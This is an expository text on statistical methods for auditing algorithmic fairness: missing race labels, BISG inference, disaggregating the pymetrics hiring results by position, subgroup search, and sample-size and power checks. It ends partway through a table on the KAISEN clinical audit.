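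An audit that finds no gap is convincing only if it could have detected one. To test this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial gaps in the triage rankings. They estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. Their estimates for planted gaps of 0.10 and 0.05 were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the study could have missed real gaps of those sizes. Extra hiring data were enough to rule out a ranking penalty for Black names as large as the one the earlier study had reported for Asian names, but the lending and triage data were not.

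These results also don't show that any employer or hospital's use of the models is unbiased. The applications were synthetic, names were the only sign of race, and the models could do little or no reasoning before answering in the main tests. An auditor would have to repeat the test with the instructions and settings that the auditee uses.

### Made-up data

Sometimes an auditor can query a system but can't get customer records. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) proposes building test data for this situation by joining datasets that share a variable. For example, one dataset might contain income and occupation, and another occupation and race. In the paper's experiments, fairness measures calculated on the joined data were close to those from real data.

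The method works less well if the shared variable doesn't explain the connection between the others. Suppose Black nurses earn less than white nurses. A simple join on occupation would give both groups of nurses the same range of incomes, so the auditor would miss any harm a lender's model does through that pay gap.

An auditee that doesn't want to release its records could instead release artificial ones modelled on them. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) tested a method that also adds noise to protect privacy. The fairness measures differed from those in the real data by less than 0.1 on average, which the paper describes as accurate enough for auditing. An error near 0.1 would be too large for many audits. In the invented fraud check, honest people in group B are seven times as likely to be flagged as those in group A, yet the two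 false positive rates differ by only 0.086.

Made-up test data can also have no connection to the system being audited. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues examined 116 of the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring software. Some of the audits that used test data generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores tend to give every group the same selection rate, however biased the real software is.

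### When group labels are missing

Real records have another common gap. Many job applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors usually leave these people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues measured how much this could matter. Suppose a group has app labelled applicants, the system selected sel of them, and x other applicants have no label. If any number of those x people could belong to the group, its true selection rate lies between

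sel / (app + x) and (sel + x) / (app + x).

Both limits assume that all x people belong to the group. The lower limit assumes that the system rejected them all, and the upper limit assumes that it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose the system selected 45 of 100 labelled applicants in a group, and the most selected group has a rate of 0.5. The reported impact ratio is 0.45/0.5 = 0.90, which meets the four-fifths rule. If another 50 unlabelled applicants all belong to the first group, its selection rate could be as low as 45/150 = 0.30 if none of them were selected, or as high as 95/150 = 0.63 if all of them were. The ratio could therefore be from 0.60 to 1.27. At the top of this range, the other group would be disadvantaged, with an impact ratio of 0.5/0.63 = 0.79.

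An auditor can narrow the range with more information or stronger assumptions.

| What the auditor assumes about the 50 unlabelled applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of them may belong to the group | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| 20 belong to the group, because it makes up 40% of labelled applicants | 0.75 | 1.08 |
| Any number may belong to the group, but the system selected exactly 20 of the 50 | 0.69 | 1.08 |

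The last row doesn't require guessing anyone's race or sex, because the auditee already knows how many unlabelled applicants its system selected. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report this number. All three rows keep the comparison group's rate at 0.5, although some unlabelled applicants might belong to that group and change its rate.

In the New York audits that disclosed how many group labels were missing, 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 under the widest assumption. If the unlabelled applicants had the same mix of groups as the labelled ones, the figure would be 28%. Both figures use the worst case for who was selected, so neither is an estimate of how many ratios are actually below 0.8.

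The widest assumption is very unlikely to be true. It requires every unlabelled applicant to belong to one group and the system to have rejected them all, which can't be true of several groups at once. The milder assumption is also doubtful. It requires people in every group to withhold their details equally often, and the research that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed suggests that they don't. It is safest to conclude that many of these audits can't support a pass but don't establish a violation either.

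Some organisations don't calculate results for a characteristic if too many labels are missing. The Department for Work and Pensions requires answers from at least 70% of claimants. Too few of the people its model flagged had completed the optional questionnaire, so the department tested only one legally protected characteristic, age, which it could work out from dates of birth. This avoids publishing unreliable figures, but it leaves race and disability unexamined. A range of possible results, even a wide one, would have told readers more. Auditors should also check that missing labels are causing the changes in their results. In the experiments in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), removing labels changed 37.3% of recommendations, but rerunning the audit with complete labels changed 53.8%.

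### Guessing race from names and addresses

US lenders generally can't ask about race except for mortgages, so regulators and auditors often infer it. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (sum of the same product over all races).

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. If Black people are four times as likely as white people to live in a certain area, someone there with that surname has a (0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1) = 80% chance of being Black. In an area where white people are four times as likely as Black people to live, the chance is 20%. An auditor who assigns each person their most likely race will label everyone with that surname in the second area as white, including those who are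 Black.

The method often labels Black people as white. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a version that also uses first names. They ran it on North Carolina voters, who report their own race when they register. It labelled 280,480 of the 433,825 Black voters (65%) as Black and 140,072 as white. The paper reports 73.9% accuracy for Black voters, but that figure is the share of people labelled Black who are Black.

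Random mistakes of this kind would make the groups look more alike, because each inferred group would contain people from the others. But real mistakes aren't random, and they can make the groups look more different. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance prices for their postcode, age and sex. When the voters were grouped by reported race, Black voters' prices were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Mixing the groups would by itself have reduced this gap to $1.71, but with inferred race it was $3.42. Both the errors and the prices varied with an area's racial make-up and wealth.

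Even within a single group, BISG's accuracy varies with wealth. *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026) found that BISG mislabelled about 40% of Black voters in the poorest areas of North Carolina and over 65% in the richest. An audit of lending could therefore count most of the better-off Black applicants as white. *STRATA* (2025) cites research on small-business lending in which such errors distorted the measured gap in approvals by up to 43%.

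Newer methods fix some of these problems. When the same researchers used language models to infer race, the error rate for Black voters did not rise with an area's income. *ℓBISG* (2026) replaces the standard surname figures with lists of names typical of each group. It was less biased than BISG for Black and white voters in Florida and North Carolina, but less accurate for Asian voters. So an auditor can't assume that a method that works better overall works better for every group. Wherever possible, it is worth asking a sample of people their race to check the inferred labels.

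Another option is to use the inferred probabilities to calculate a range for the disparity. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) did this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* for the US tax authority, which doesn't record taxpayers' race. They estimated that it audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Even the lower end of that range is a large disparity, so the researchers could reach a clear conclusion without knowing any individual's race.

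## Breaking results down by decision, group and person

Once an auditor has the records, they have to decide how to group them. A vendor of screening software may serve a hundred employers, each with several vacancies, and many people apply for more than one vacancy. The auditor can calculate results for the whole vendor, one employer, one vacancy or one applicant, and a system that looks fair at one level can look very unfair at another.

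### How an average hides a gap

Suppose an employer uses the same software to fill a warehouse job and a finance job, and 200 Black and 200 white people apply for each.

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 140/200 = 70% | 100/200 = 50% | 0.71 |
| Finance job | 100/200 = 50% | 140/200 = 70% | 0.71 |
| Both jobs | 240/400 = 60% | 240/400 = 60% | 1.00 |

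The recommendations for each job violate the four-fifths rule, but when the jobs are combined, the groups have equal recommendation rates. That overall equality doesn't help a Black applicant who wanted the finance job, because the extra warehouse recommendations went to other people.

Combined results can hide a gap even when every job's gap points in the same direction. Suppose another employer has ten vacancies, each with 100 Black and 100 white applicants, and the software always recommends 60% of the white applicants. It recommends 56% of the Black applicants for nine of the jobs and 30% for the tenth. Overall, it recommends 53.4% of Black applicants, so its impact ratio is 0.89 and it passes. The tenth job's ratio is 0.5, but the overall ratio is much higher because it includes the other nine jobs.

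### A study of 1,746 positions

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden gaps of this kind in the records of pymetrics, the company that screens candidates with psychological games. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. They run from December 2018 to December 2022, so they don't cover the company's later models. Pymetrics supplied the data voluntarily, under an agreement that gave it no veto over the findings.

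For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position.

Applicants who were recommended did not necessarily get an interview or a job. The researchers treated everyone who wasn't recommended as rejected, which is plausible because the average position received 2,404 applications and staff probably couldn't have read them all. But the researchers had no records of the employers' final decisions, and they cite research on smaller applicant pools in which 18–31% of the candidates ranked in the bottom half still made the shortlist.

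At each position, the researchers counted a racial gap as adverse impact only if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, meaning that

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

was at least 1.96. Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates of the most selected group and the group being tested, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. In the invented finance job, z is 4.1. If only 20 people from each group had applied, the same selection rates would give a z of 1.3, and the job would not count because chance could easily produce such a gap.

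When an auditor tests hundreds of positions, some will show a significant gap by chance. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter standard designed to keep false alarms to at most 5% of flagged positions on average. It cut the number of positions flagged for adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82, of which about four might be false alarms.

### The results by position

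Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5/58.3 = 0.90, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. The results for individual positions were much worse.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
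| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| The group's applications to those positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
| People in the group who applied to at least one | 36,921 (30.7%) | 105,118 (18.5%) |
| Estimated lost recommendations | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The last row estimates how many more applications the models would have recommended at those positions if the group's selection rate had matched the most selected group's. Dividing this estimate by the number of applications gives the average gap in selection rates, which was 29 percentage points for Black applicants and 25 for Asian applicants. In the pooled figures, the gaps are only about 6 and 5 points.

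These results resemble the ten vacancies more than the two jobs, because dilution probably hid more than cancellation did. Only 4 of the 877 positions tested for white applicants showed adverse impact on them, so large gaps in the opposite direction were rare. Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, gives an account closer to cancellation in Smith (2026), *Q&A*. She describes a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, and says this is roughly the pattern they found.

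The table's percentages for Black applicants all describe the same 82 positions and are easy to mix up. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the study's own authors, gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but that is the share of applications; the share of applicants is 30.7%. The full headline of Lichtenberg's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (2026) has the same error. The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions the researchers could test, since the other 974 had too little information about applicants' race.

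The study also gives an overall impact ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants, which differs from the 0.90 because it is an average of the ratios at individual positions. White applicants have a ratio of 0.962 on this measure because another group was the most selected at some positions. In a pooled calculation, the most selected group always has a ratio of exactly 1. Both figures for Black applicants are above 0.8, so neither reveals the 82 positions.

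Sorting the positions by occupation helps only a little. The table gives the results for Black applicants in five occupations, with the number of affected positions calculated from the study's percentages.

| Occupation | Average impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and finance | 0.834 | 115 | 16 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.809 | 48 | 8 |
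| Management | 0.873 | 34 | 5 |
| Sales | 0.937 | 64 | 2 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.646 | 8 | 2 |

An auditor who looked only at the averages would investigate architecture and engineering and miss the much larger number of affected positions in business and finance.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that pooling is at best an incomplete reading of the EEOC's guidelines, which were meant to identify discrimination by a single employer. But New York City's rules for bias audits appear to let an auditor merge data from several employers. Whatever the law requires, a position is a sensible unit to test because that is where someone gets or loses a chance at a job. Pooling is still useful for positions with too few applicants to test separately, provided the audit also reports how many such positions there were.

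About 60% of applicants have no recorded race. The researchers expect that this made them undercount the harm, which is probably right for the number of people and positions affected. But the percentages could be wrong in either direction, as with the missing labels in New York's audits. Much of the missing information may be due to employers, who decide whether pymetrics can ask for it. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues), the outside audit that pymetrics paid for, reports the company's figure that over 75% of players completed its survey. If an employer doesn't allow the survey, its positions drop out of the analysis, but the ratios for other employers' positions stay accurate.

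The 82 positions are also not a count of violations of US law. Only 16% of applicants listed the United States as their country, more than half listed none, and the most common city was London. Even for jobs in the US, adverse impact doesn't prove a violation, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

### What earlier examinations asked

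Pymetrics had already passed several checks. According to *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), its patent reports a test that found no statistically significant differences by race, sex or age in the scores of several customers' workers and candidates. The test pooled the scores from all these customers, so it could easily miss a gap at one of them.

The company's own researchers later studied 60 models that had screened about 400,000 candidates. They reported an average impact ratio of 0.93 for Black candidates compared with white ones. Bommasani and colleagues criticise this analysis for giving only aggregate results, but it did report how much the ratios varied between models, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have been below 0.8. That is close to what the 2026 study found, although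 the two studies used different tests.

Reporting how many models fell below the threshold would have been clearer. *Gender equity in hiring* does this for a personality-based hiring algorithm. It separates 124 models in which women's rate was equal to or lower than men's from 84 that favoured women. The average impact ratio was about 0.9 in both sets, and 8 models in the first set and 3 in the second were below 0.8. Averaging women's rate divided by men's across all 208 models would have given a result close to 1.

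In summer 2020, Wilson and colleagues, as outside auditors, checked whether pymetrics's code applied the four-fifths rule before the company released a model. They read the code and the records of seven completed client projects. They also tried to get a biased model through by manipulating the data about a client's employees. The code caught or corrected every biased model they produced, and they concluded that pymetrics had passed.

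That conclusion is compatible with the later findings. Before release, the code tests each model on a reference group, typically more than 10,000 earlier players, with equal proportions from each protected group. Applicants for a particular job may differ from the reference group, so a model can pass this test and still produce a large gap once deployed. Wilson and colleagues raised this concern, but they couldn't directly check how representative the reference group was.

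Pymetrics said it also tested models on real applicants each year and replaced any that failed. The audit did not cover those tests. The 82 positions suggest that the tests did not prevent every large gap, but the 2026 study doesn't report whether pymetrics later withdrew any of the models.

Lichtenberg observes that the new study accepts pymetrics' arithmetic but disputes its choice of question. Pymetrics (2023) advertised that it removed bias from each of its algorithms. Testing positions individually is therefore a fair test of that claim, which a pooled result can't confirm.

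### Black women and Black men

The results depend on the choice of groups as well as the choice of positions. When the researchers grouped applicants by sex alone, they found adverse impact on women at 17 positions, which received only 0.6% of women's applications. When they grouped applicants by both race and sex, they found adverse impact on Black women at 56 positions, which received 43.8% of Black women's applications, and on Black men at 71 positions, which received 35.4% of Black men's applications.

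These percentages are much higher than the 25.9% for all Black applicants, partly because the researchers compared each group with the most selected of eight groups instead of the most selected of four. The highest of eight rates is usually higher than the highest of four, and it is more likely to be high by chance because the groups are smaller. An auditor who wants to know how much race and sex matter together should keep the comparison group fixed, for example by comparing both Black women and Black men with white men.

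The outside audit left out such combinations because regulators did not recognise them as protected groups, although pymetrics had expressed interest in studying them. Wilson and colleagues explain that the company could have faced a legal dispute if it had chosen a less accurate model to meet a standard the regulations don't include.

### People rejected everywhere

Even an audit of every position can't show whether the same people are rejected each time. Suppose the same 1,000 people apply to two employers, and each employer rejects 500 of them. If the decisions are unrelated, both employers will reject about 250 of the same people. If both use the same model, they will reject the same 500. Each employer's rejection rate is 50% in either case, and the impact ratios could be perfect.

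Bommasani and colleagues use the term systemic rejection for what happens to a person whom the software rejects for every position they apply to. They compare how often it happens with a baseline of independent decisions. For someone who applies to k positions with rejection rates r₁, r₂ and so on, the baseline is

P(rejected everywhere) = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ.

The average rejection rate in the data was 41.8%. If four positions each rejected people independently at that rate, about 3% of applicants would be rejected by all four (0.418⁴ ≈ 0.03). Among people who actually applied to four positions, 10% were rejected by all of them. That is also well above the study's own baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate.

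Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% (about 21 people) were rejected everywhere. That figure appears in the study's abstract, but the figure for four positions is better evidence because it covers 35,712 people, of whom about 3,600 were rejected everywhere. Most applicants (84%) applied only once, so the data can't show how they would have done elsewhere.

The vendor's design makes some repeated rejections unavoidable. Employers shared 42 of the models, and someone who applies to two positions that use the same model gets the same score twice. Few applicants were in that situation. More often, the models were different but used the same game results, which pymetrics stores and reuses for 330 days. If two models give similar weight to the same results, they will tend to reject the same people.

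A rate above the baseline does not by itself show that a shared vendor is to blame, because some applicants are stronger than others. Suppose half of applicants are strong and half are weak, and every employer rejects 20% of the strong ones and 80% of the weak ones. The overall rejection rate is 50%, so the baseline for four applications is 0.5⁴ = 6%. But the true share of people rejected by all four employers is (0.2⁴ + 0.8⁴)/2 = 21%, even though no employers share software.

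To see what happens without a single vendor, the researchers reanalysed an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. They treated CVs with the same name and some other matching details as one applicant, and counted how many applicants got no reply from any company. The results were close to the baseline. For example, 28.9% of applicants with four applications got no reply, compared with an expected 33.3%.

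This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and his co-authors deliberately made their fictitious applicants about equally appealing, which removes the differences in ability that would lead real employers to reject the same people. Following real applicants who were screened by several different vendors, or by people, would be more informative. The pymetrics data show that rejections cluster on the same individuals, but not how much of the clustering comes from employers sharing a vendor.

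A simulation shows roughly how the clustering affects applicants. Pymetrics ran its models on a random sample of applicants, which produced results for 939 people and 495 models. Even the least successful person got 52 recommendations, but many of those would have been for jobs that the person would never apply for. The researchers therefore also considered only models that shared at least one applicant with those the person had actually faced. Under this more realistic assumption, people would need 25 applications to bring their chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

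How unfair this is depends on whether the games predict job performance. If they do, repeated rejection may reflect a poor fit for those jobs. If they don't, one employer after another makes the same mistake about the same person. The study had no measure of how well applicants would have done at work. In Smith, Bana recommends that employers let a random subset of applicants through the screening stage and see how they do, which would begin to show whether the games predict performance.

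An employer can't count the people rejected everywhere, because it sees only the applications it receives. The vendor can, if it gives each applicant an identifier that stays the same across employers, as pymetrics did. An auditor examining a vendor should ask for that identifier along with the scores.

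## Searching for harmed subgroups, and knowing when the search was too weak

In the pymetrics hiring records, grouping applicants by race and sex together revealed adverse impact on Black women that grouping by sex alone had mostly hidden. The researchers knew which combination to try, but an auditor with a dozen recorded attributes has millions of combinations and needs a way to search them for the worst-treated group. If the search finds nothing, the auditor also has to judge whether that is good evidence that no group is harmed, because many subgroups contain too few people for the auditor to detect even a large gap.

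### Fairness gerrymandering

A hypothetical lender has equal numbers of Black and white applicants, and equal numbers of men and women within each race. Its system approves every Black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else.

| Approved | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 100/100 | 0/100 | 50% |
| White applicants | 0/100 | 100/100 | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

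A system that rejects every Black woman and every white man can still have equal approval rates across races and across sexes, so an auditor who checks race and sex separately will miss the problem. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives this example and names the problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

A developer who closes the gaps for race and for sex separately may unintentionally leave gaps for their combinations. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) tested this in *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, using four public datasets on crime, law students, course grades and income. They trained some models to equalise false positive rates for one attribute at a time, and others to limit the gaps for subgroups directly. On three of the datasets, the first kind of model had much larger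 subgroup gaps. On the law school data, the two kinds did about equally well. The researchers measured the gaps on the same data they had used for training, so the gaps could be larger for new people.

### Turning the search into a prediction problem

The method in the 2017 paper has three steps. The auditor first chooses a family of subgroups. The family can't include every possible set of people, because any imperfect system is unfair to the set of people it got wrong. So Kearns and colleagues consider only groups that a simple rule can describe using protected attributes. One such family contains every combination of attributes, such as "women over 50 with a disability". Another defines each group by weighting the attributes, adding them up, and including everyone whose total is above a cutoff.

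Next, the auditor needs a way to compare a small group that has a large gap with a large group that has a small one. For false positives, the measure is

weighted gap = (share of all people who are in the subgroup and should not be flagged) × |subgroup's false positive rate − overall false positive rate|.

In the invented fraud check, 180 of the 1,000 claimants are honest people in group B. Their false positive rate is 10%, and the overall rate is 28/900 = 3.1%. The weighted gap is 0.18 × 0.069 = 0.0124. Across 1,000 claimants, this means the system flags 12.4 more honest people in group B than it would at the overall rate.

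Weighting each subgroup's gap by its size stops a chance result in a tiny subgroup from dominating the search, but it can also hide real harm to tiny subgroups. If the auditor tolerates a weighted gap of 0.01, a subgroup with less than 1% of the population can never exceed the limit, even if the system flags every honest person in it. An audit should therefore also report each subgroup's size and unweighted gap.

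In the last step, the auditor gives every honest claimant a number. In the fraud check, a flagged person gets 1 − 0.031 = 0.969 and an unflagged person gets −0.031. The sum over any subgroup is the number of extra people flagged. For group B, the sum is 18 × 0.969 − 162 × 0.031, or about 12.4 again. The subgroup with the highest sum is the worst treated.

Finding that subgroup is an ordinary machine-learning task. The software looks for a rule, using only protected attributes, that includes as many of the flagged people and as few of the unflagged people as possible. If it finds a good rule, that rule describes the harmed group. Searching again with the goal reversed finds groups that the system flags unusually rarely. The auditor needs each person's protected attributes, decision and true outcome, but not the system's other inputs or its code.

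### Why a search can miss the worst group

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) counts the subgroups formed by combining protected attributes in several sets of US census records. Four attributes gave 1,229 subgroups, and twelve gave 56,008,799. A computer can easily check 1,229 subgroups one by one, but each added attribute multiplies the total.

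A better algorithm can't always avoid this problem. Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for an unfair subgroup is about as hard as a well-known learning problem. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm solves that problem for every dataset, even when the groups are defined by simple rules. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends hardness results of this kind for groups defined by a weighted total. It also points to much more progress for families of groups small enough to list in full. These proofs concern the worst case, and data from a real system may be much easier to search.

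In practice, auditors use heuristics, which are fast methods without a guarantee. The heuristic in both Kearns papers fits a linear regression to the numbers described above and takes the people with high predictions as the subgroup. Any gap it finds is real in the data, but it may miss a subgroup with a worse one. In the 2018 study, training against the heuristic cut the largest weighted gap from 0.028 to below 0.0028. An exhaustive check of 400 subgroups confirmed this, but those subgroups were based on only two attributes, which is an easy case.

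The heuristic did worse on harder data. Němeček and colleagues used mixed-integer optimisation, a technique that can prove it has found the best answer if it runs for long enough. On samples of 50,000 people from California, it consistently found larger gaps than the Kearns heuristic among groups defined by a weighted total, even when limited to five minutes. For combinations like "women over 50", it found the worst group and proved that no other was worse. They searched census outcomes, so the comparison is evidence about the search methods and not about any deployed system. An auditor who relies on the heuristic could still pass a system because it missed a gap that a better search would have found.

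The same paper shows that, for selection rates, the subgroup with the largest weighted gap is always the one whose share of the selected people differs most from its share of the rejected people. The same is true of false positives if the auditor looks only at people who should not be flagged. In the fraud check, group B makes up 64% of the honest people who were flagged and 19% of those who weren't. Most readers will understand these percentages more easily than a weighted gap of 0.0124.

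### What each kind of search gives an auditor

Other methods look for different kinds of failure and return different things.

| Method | What it looks for | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup fairness search | The largest weighted gap in a chosen rate, among groups defined by protected attributes | A description of one group and its gap |
| Slice finding | Parts of the data where the system makes many errors, using any recorded feature | A list of features or combinations to investigate |
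| Subset scanning | The group whose predicted risk differs most significantly from its actual outcomes | A description of the group, the direction of the error and a significance test |
| Multicalibration check | A group for which a given score doesn't mean what it should | The group, the score and the size of the error |

Slice finding is the most useful method for repair because it can search beyond protected attributes. In a welfare system, it might show that most errors affect people who apply on paper. Paper applicants aren't a protected group, but an agency could fix the problem, which might help older claimants in particular.

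*Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) introduced a form of subset scanning that considers every subgroup the recorded features can define. Kearns and colleagues object that such a broad search runs a severe risk of finding patterns that are due to chance. Zhang and Neill guard against this with a bootstrap test, which repeats the scan on simulated outcomes to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. They can also penalise complicated subgroup descriptions. The objection is still a good reason to prefer a short list of features when the data are limited.

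*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) later scanned COMPAS for bias. A comparison of false positive rates showed a highly significant gap for Black defendants and an even more significant one for Black men, but a comparison of how often people with the same prediction reoffended showed no significant racial bias. Both results fit the earlier dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, and they show that auditors with a better search method still have to decide which errors matter.

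Ursula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed multicalibration, a standard for scores, independently of Kearns and colleagues and at about the same time. A score is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated both overall and within every subgroup in a chosen family. Suppose 1,000 people score 30% and 300 of them are sick, so the score is calibrated for the group as a whole. If 100 of the 1,000 are Black women over 50, and 60 of those women are sick, their score is only half their true risk.

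The developer can use a failure like this to correct the score for that group, and repeat this until no large errors remain. The standard suits a hospital where doctors read the score as a probability. But like ordinary calibration, it does not equalise false positive rates when base rates differ.

### How many people a clean result needs

*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) points out that a search can find no gap because there is no disparity, because the auditor looked at the wrong features, or because the groups were too small for the test to detect anything. The printed result can look identical in all three cases.

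The third possibility is the easiest to check, because an auditor can work out beforehand how many people the test needs. Power is the chance that a test detects a gap that really exists. For a test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true error rates. Telling a 10% error rate from a 15% one requires 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 people per group. With 200 per group, the auditor would miss the gap about two times in three.

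Smaller gaps are much harder to detect. Telling a 10% rate from a 12.5% rate takes about 2,500 people per group. Enlarging the majority group helps only up to a point. An auditor who knew the majority's 10% rate exactly would still need about 400 people from the minority to detect a 15% rate there.

These figures count only the people in the rate's denominator, which for a false negative rate are the people who truly have the property. If 10% of patients are sick, getting 680 sick patients in each group takes about 6,800 patients per group. An audit can therefore have thousands of records and still be too small.

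Finding no errors in a small sample is weak evidence that the error rate is low. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so error rates up to about 3/n remain plausible. Suppose an auditor checks 30 honest claimants who are Black women over 50 and finds that the system flagged none of them. Their true false positive rate could still be about 10%, which is group B's rate in the invented fraud check. To rule out a rate above 1%, the auditor would have to check about 300 of these claimants and find that none were flagged.

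### False alarms from many tests

A search that examines many groups can also produce false alarms. If an auditor tests 100 subgroups at the usual 5% significance level and the system treats them all equally, about five will show a significant gap by chance. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 99.4%.

The worst group in a search also tends to look worse than it is. Suppose each of 100 subgroups has 50 honest people and an underlying false positive rate of 10%. The system will typically flag 11 people in the unluckiest group, an apparent rate of 22%. An auditor who reports only that group will describe a disparity that doesn't exist.

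The simplest protection is to split the records at random, search one part for harmed groups, and test only those groups on the other part. In this example, the unluckiest group's rate would fall back to about 10% in the new records. Němeček and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained models to keep the weighted gap below a limit, which was 0.01 for most datasets. The models met the limit almost exactly on the 10,000 training records. On another 10,000 records, the worst gap was usually slightly above the limit, but mostly less than 1.5 times the limit.

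Splitting the data leaves fewer people for each test, which weakens the tests for small groups most. A permutation test avoids the split. The auditor shuffles the group labels among people with the same true outcome, reruns the whole search, and records the largest gap. After a thousand repetitions, the auditor knows how large a gap the search usually finds when the labels are random. For a fixed list of groups, a correction like the one in the pymetrics study is enough.

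Correcting for a huge number of tests increases the required sample size less than one might expect. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 56 million tests, the 1.96 in the sample-size formula becomes about 6.1, and the number of people needed per group rises about sixfold, from 680 to about 4,200. Most of the 56 million groups will have far fewer members than that, so a broad search can confirm harm only in the larger ones.

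A rule with a fixed cutoff and no significance test can still raise false alarms. If a system selects people from two groups of 20 applicants at the same true rate of 50%, the observed impact ratio will fall below 0.8 about 46% of the time. With 1,000 applicants in each group, it almost never will.

### KAISEN: when each part of a clinical audit stops working

Roy and colleagues tested a complete audit procedure by deliberately breaking its assumptions. They used synthetic patients because the test required knowing the ground truth. Their software generated three separate cohorts, each with 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases. Patients differed in 15 attributes, including race, sex, income, insurance and housing. The risk models didn't use these attributes directly, but other clinical features contained some information about them.

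For each attribute, the study measured the largest gap between any two groups in either true positive rate or false positive rate. It then calculated the smallest gap the audit could reliably detect, given the number of sick patients in the attribute's smallest group. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the diseases, with gaps in percentage points.

| Attribute | Largest gap | Sick patients in the smallest group | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
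|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 51 | 39 | 29 | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 | 9 | 60 | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 | 123 | 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 | 30 | 33 | 0 of 16 |
| Sex | 3 | 149 | 15 | 0 of 16 |
| Race and insurance combined | 70 | 3 | 102 | Not tested |

The gap for race was larger than the gap for food security, but it was significant for fewer diseases because the smallest racial group had only nine sick patients. An auditor who reported only significance would rank the two in the wrong order. Age had no significant gaps, but the audit could not reliably detect an age gap smaller than 33 points. Sex also had no significant gaps, and in this case the observed gap was small, but the audit could have missed a ten-point gap between men and women.

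A large gap between groups defined by both race and insurance can mean very little. If a group has only three sick patients, the model can catch none, one, two or all three of them, so chance can easily produce a huge gap. The smallest detectable gap is over 100 percentage points, which is larger than any gap can be, so no result could have been convincing. Roy and colleagues had not planned a significance test for these combinations, and they rightly decline to call the gaps findings.

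The detectable gap is only a rough guide. It was larger than the gap the audit found for 12 of the 15 single attributes, yet 10 of those 12 still had significant gaps for most diseases. One likely reason is that the formula assumes both groups are as small as the smallest one. Still, the ratio of observed gap to detectable gap predicted the number of significant results better than the observed gap alone (rank correlation 0.78 versus 0.56).

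The study also tested the later parts of an audit, which look for a cause, try a repair and watch for changes over time.

| Part of the audit | When it worked | When it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the cause | Named the right cause in 144 of 144 controlled cases | Named the right cause in 0 of 48 cases when it examined the wrong features |
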